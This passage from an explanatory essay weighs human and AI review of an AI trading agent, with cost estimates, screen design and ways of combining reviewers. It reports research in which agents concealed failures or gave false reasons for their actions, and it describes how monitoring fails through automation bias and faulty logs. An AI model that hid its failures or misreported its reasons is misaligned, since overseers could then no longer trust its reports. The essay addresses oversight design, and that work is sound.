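Participants in the web-search experiment took nearly four minutes per answer. At that speed, a reviewer working eight hours without a break could check about 120 trades. A model that proposes 1,000 trades a day would need more than eight reviewers, and they would still miss many errors.

Suppose reviewers catch 54% of faulty trades and wrongly reject 8% of sound ones, the rates implied by the experiment's usual display. Suppose also that one trade in 1,000 is faulty, a sound trade earns $500, and reviewers cost $100 an hour. For every 1,000 trades, the firm forgoes about $40,000 of profit on rejected sound trades and pays about $6,700 for the reviewers' time. Approval is worthwhile only if a faulty trade loses more than about $86,000, roughly 170 times the profit on a sound one. A firm can therefore justify approval for a few very large positions but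 hardly for routine trades.

Requiring the operator's approval also delayed orders for volatile shares by 20 to 120 minutes, according to AllPath's agent. One sale of Micron shares, intended for prices above $1,050, went through at $1,038, about 1% lower.

Changes to permissions and limits are better candidates for human review. They are infrequent, each affects many later trades, and a few hours' delay usually does little harm. In AllPath, only the operator can activate a strategy or change a trading limit. Some rule changes can take effect before they are reviewed, provided the firm sets a date for the review. If new rules that increase risk expired after three days unless somebody renewed them, an unwanted one could not last for eight days. A rule that limits losses should stay in force until somebody decides to remove it.

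An exemption for trades that reduce risk should apply only up to the size of the position the trade is meant to close or hedge, and software can check that before sending the order. AllPath never blocks the closing of an option position because of its value, since that could trap the operator in a losing position. But a blanket exemption would also have covered the order from Citigroup's trader, who was trying to reduce risk.

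### What a reviewer needs to see

Citigroup's final window displayed the order's correct total and the trader still clicked OK, so information alone is not enough. The system could have asked the trader to retype the intended value before showing the total. Software would then have compared $58 million with $196 billion and blocked the order. The software needed the trader to supply the intended value, but it could have made the comparison that the trader got wrong.

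The information also has to be current. AllPath's approval screen recalculates the difference between the old and proposed rules each time the operator opens it, and warns if the strategy has changed since the agent made the proposal. For an order, it shows the price that triggered it and the latest price. In Zhang's example, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the price has risen to $164.15 by the time of review. The screen shows the 6.2% increase, so the operator can see that the reason for buying no longer applies.

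Reviewers need evidence from somewhere other than the agent, such as the broker's record of completed trades. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach sounded reasonable. In an earlier test of three designs with 12 people, reviewers found errors least often when they saw a flowchart of the agent's approach. They found errors most often with a list of the task's requirements and evidence for each, but this design also took them the longest to review.

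It is just as important to show supervisors what information is missing. Several participants wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted. After the problem with draft strategies, AllPath's developers added a permanent "not monitored" label to strategies that the program does not watch. A trading firm could mark any model whose data feed has stopped, and rank alerts by the money at risk. At Citigroup, one line showing the value of the whole basket would have been more useful than 711 warnings about its parts, though the trader might have clicked past that too.

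Reviewers get tired even with good screens. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. Planting errors is one way to test whether these measures work. An investment committee, for example, could plant decoy signals, provided software cancels any that a reviewer approves. With 50 decoys, the committee could estimate the reviewers' miss rate to within about 14 percentage points.

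### Can AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer would read all 711 warnings without losing concentration at the end of a shift. AllPath's nightly review has already done some of this work. It found the faulty limit on Nvidia stock and, in another case, removed two rules that an earlier review had added. An independent reviewer also caught 13 software faults before they reached the live system, but the paper does not specify whether this reviewer was a person or an AI.

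There is little evidence on how often AI reviewers catch errors in live trading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is still difficult to build agents that reliably check their own work. If the reviewer uses the same model as the trading agent, both may make the same mistake. A different model helps less if it reads the same faulty records. For example, AllPath's log listed the five missing trades as submitted, so an AI reviewer would also have needed the broker's records to notice that they were missing.

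The share of faulty trades caught also depends on how a firm combines AI and human review. Suppose an AI catches 80% of faulty trades and a person catches 54%, and their misses are unrelated. If either can block a trade, together they catch 91%, though they also block more sound trades. If the person reviews only the trades the AI flags, and both must agree to block one, they catch 43%, fewer than the person would alone. People with automation bias may drift towards the second arrangement without any change in policy, because they stop checking the trades the AI has passed.

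Some decisions depend on what the operator wants. Participants in the web-search studies often changed their minds about what counted as a good answer, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain important even as models improve. AllPath's operator vetoed two trades because of a belief about the chip industry that the proposals did not mention. If the operator wrote that belief into the strategy, an AI reviewer could flag future trades that conflict with it, and the operator would need to step in only to make an exception or when their view changed.
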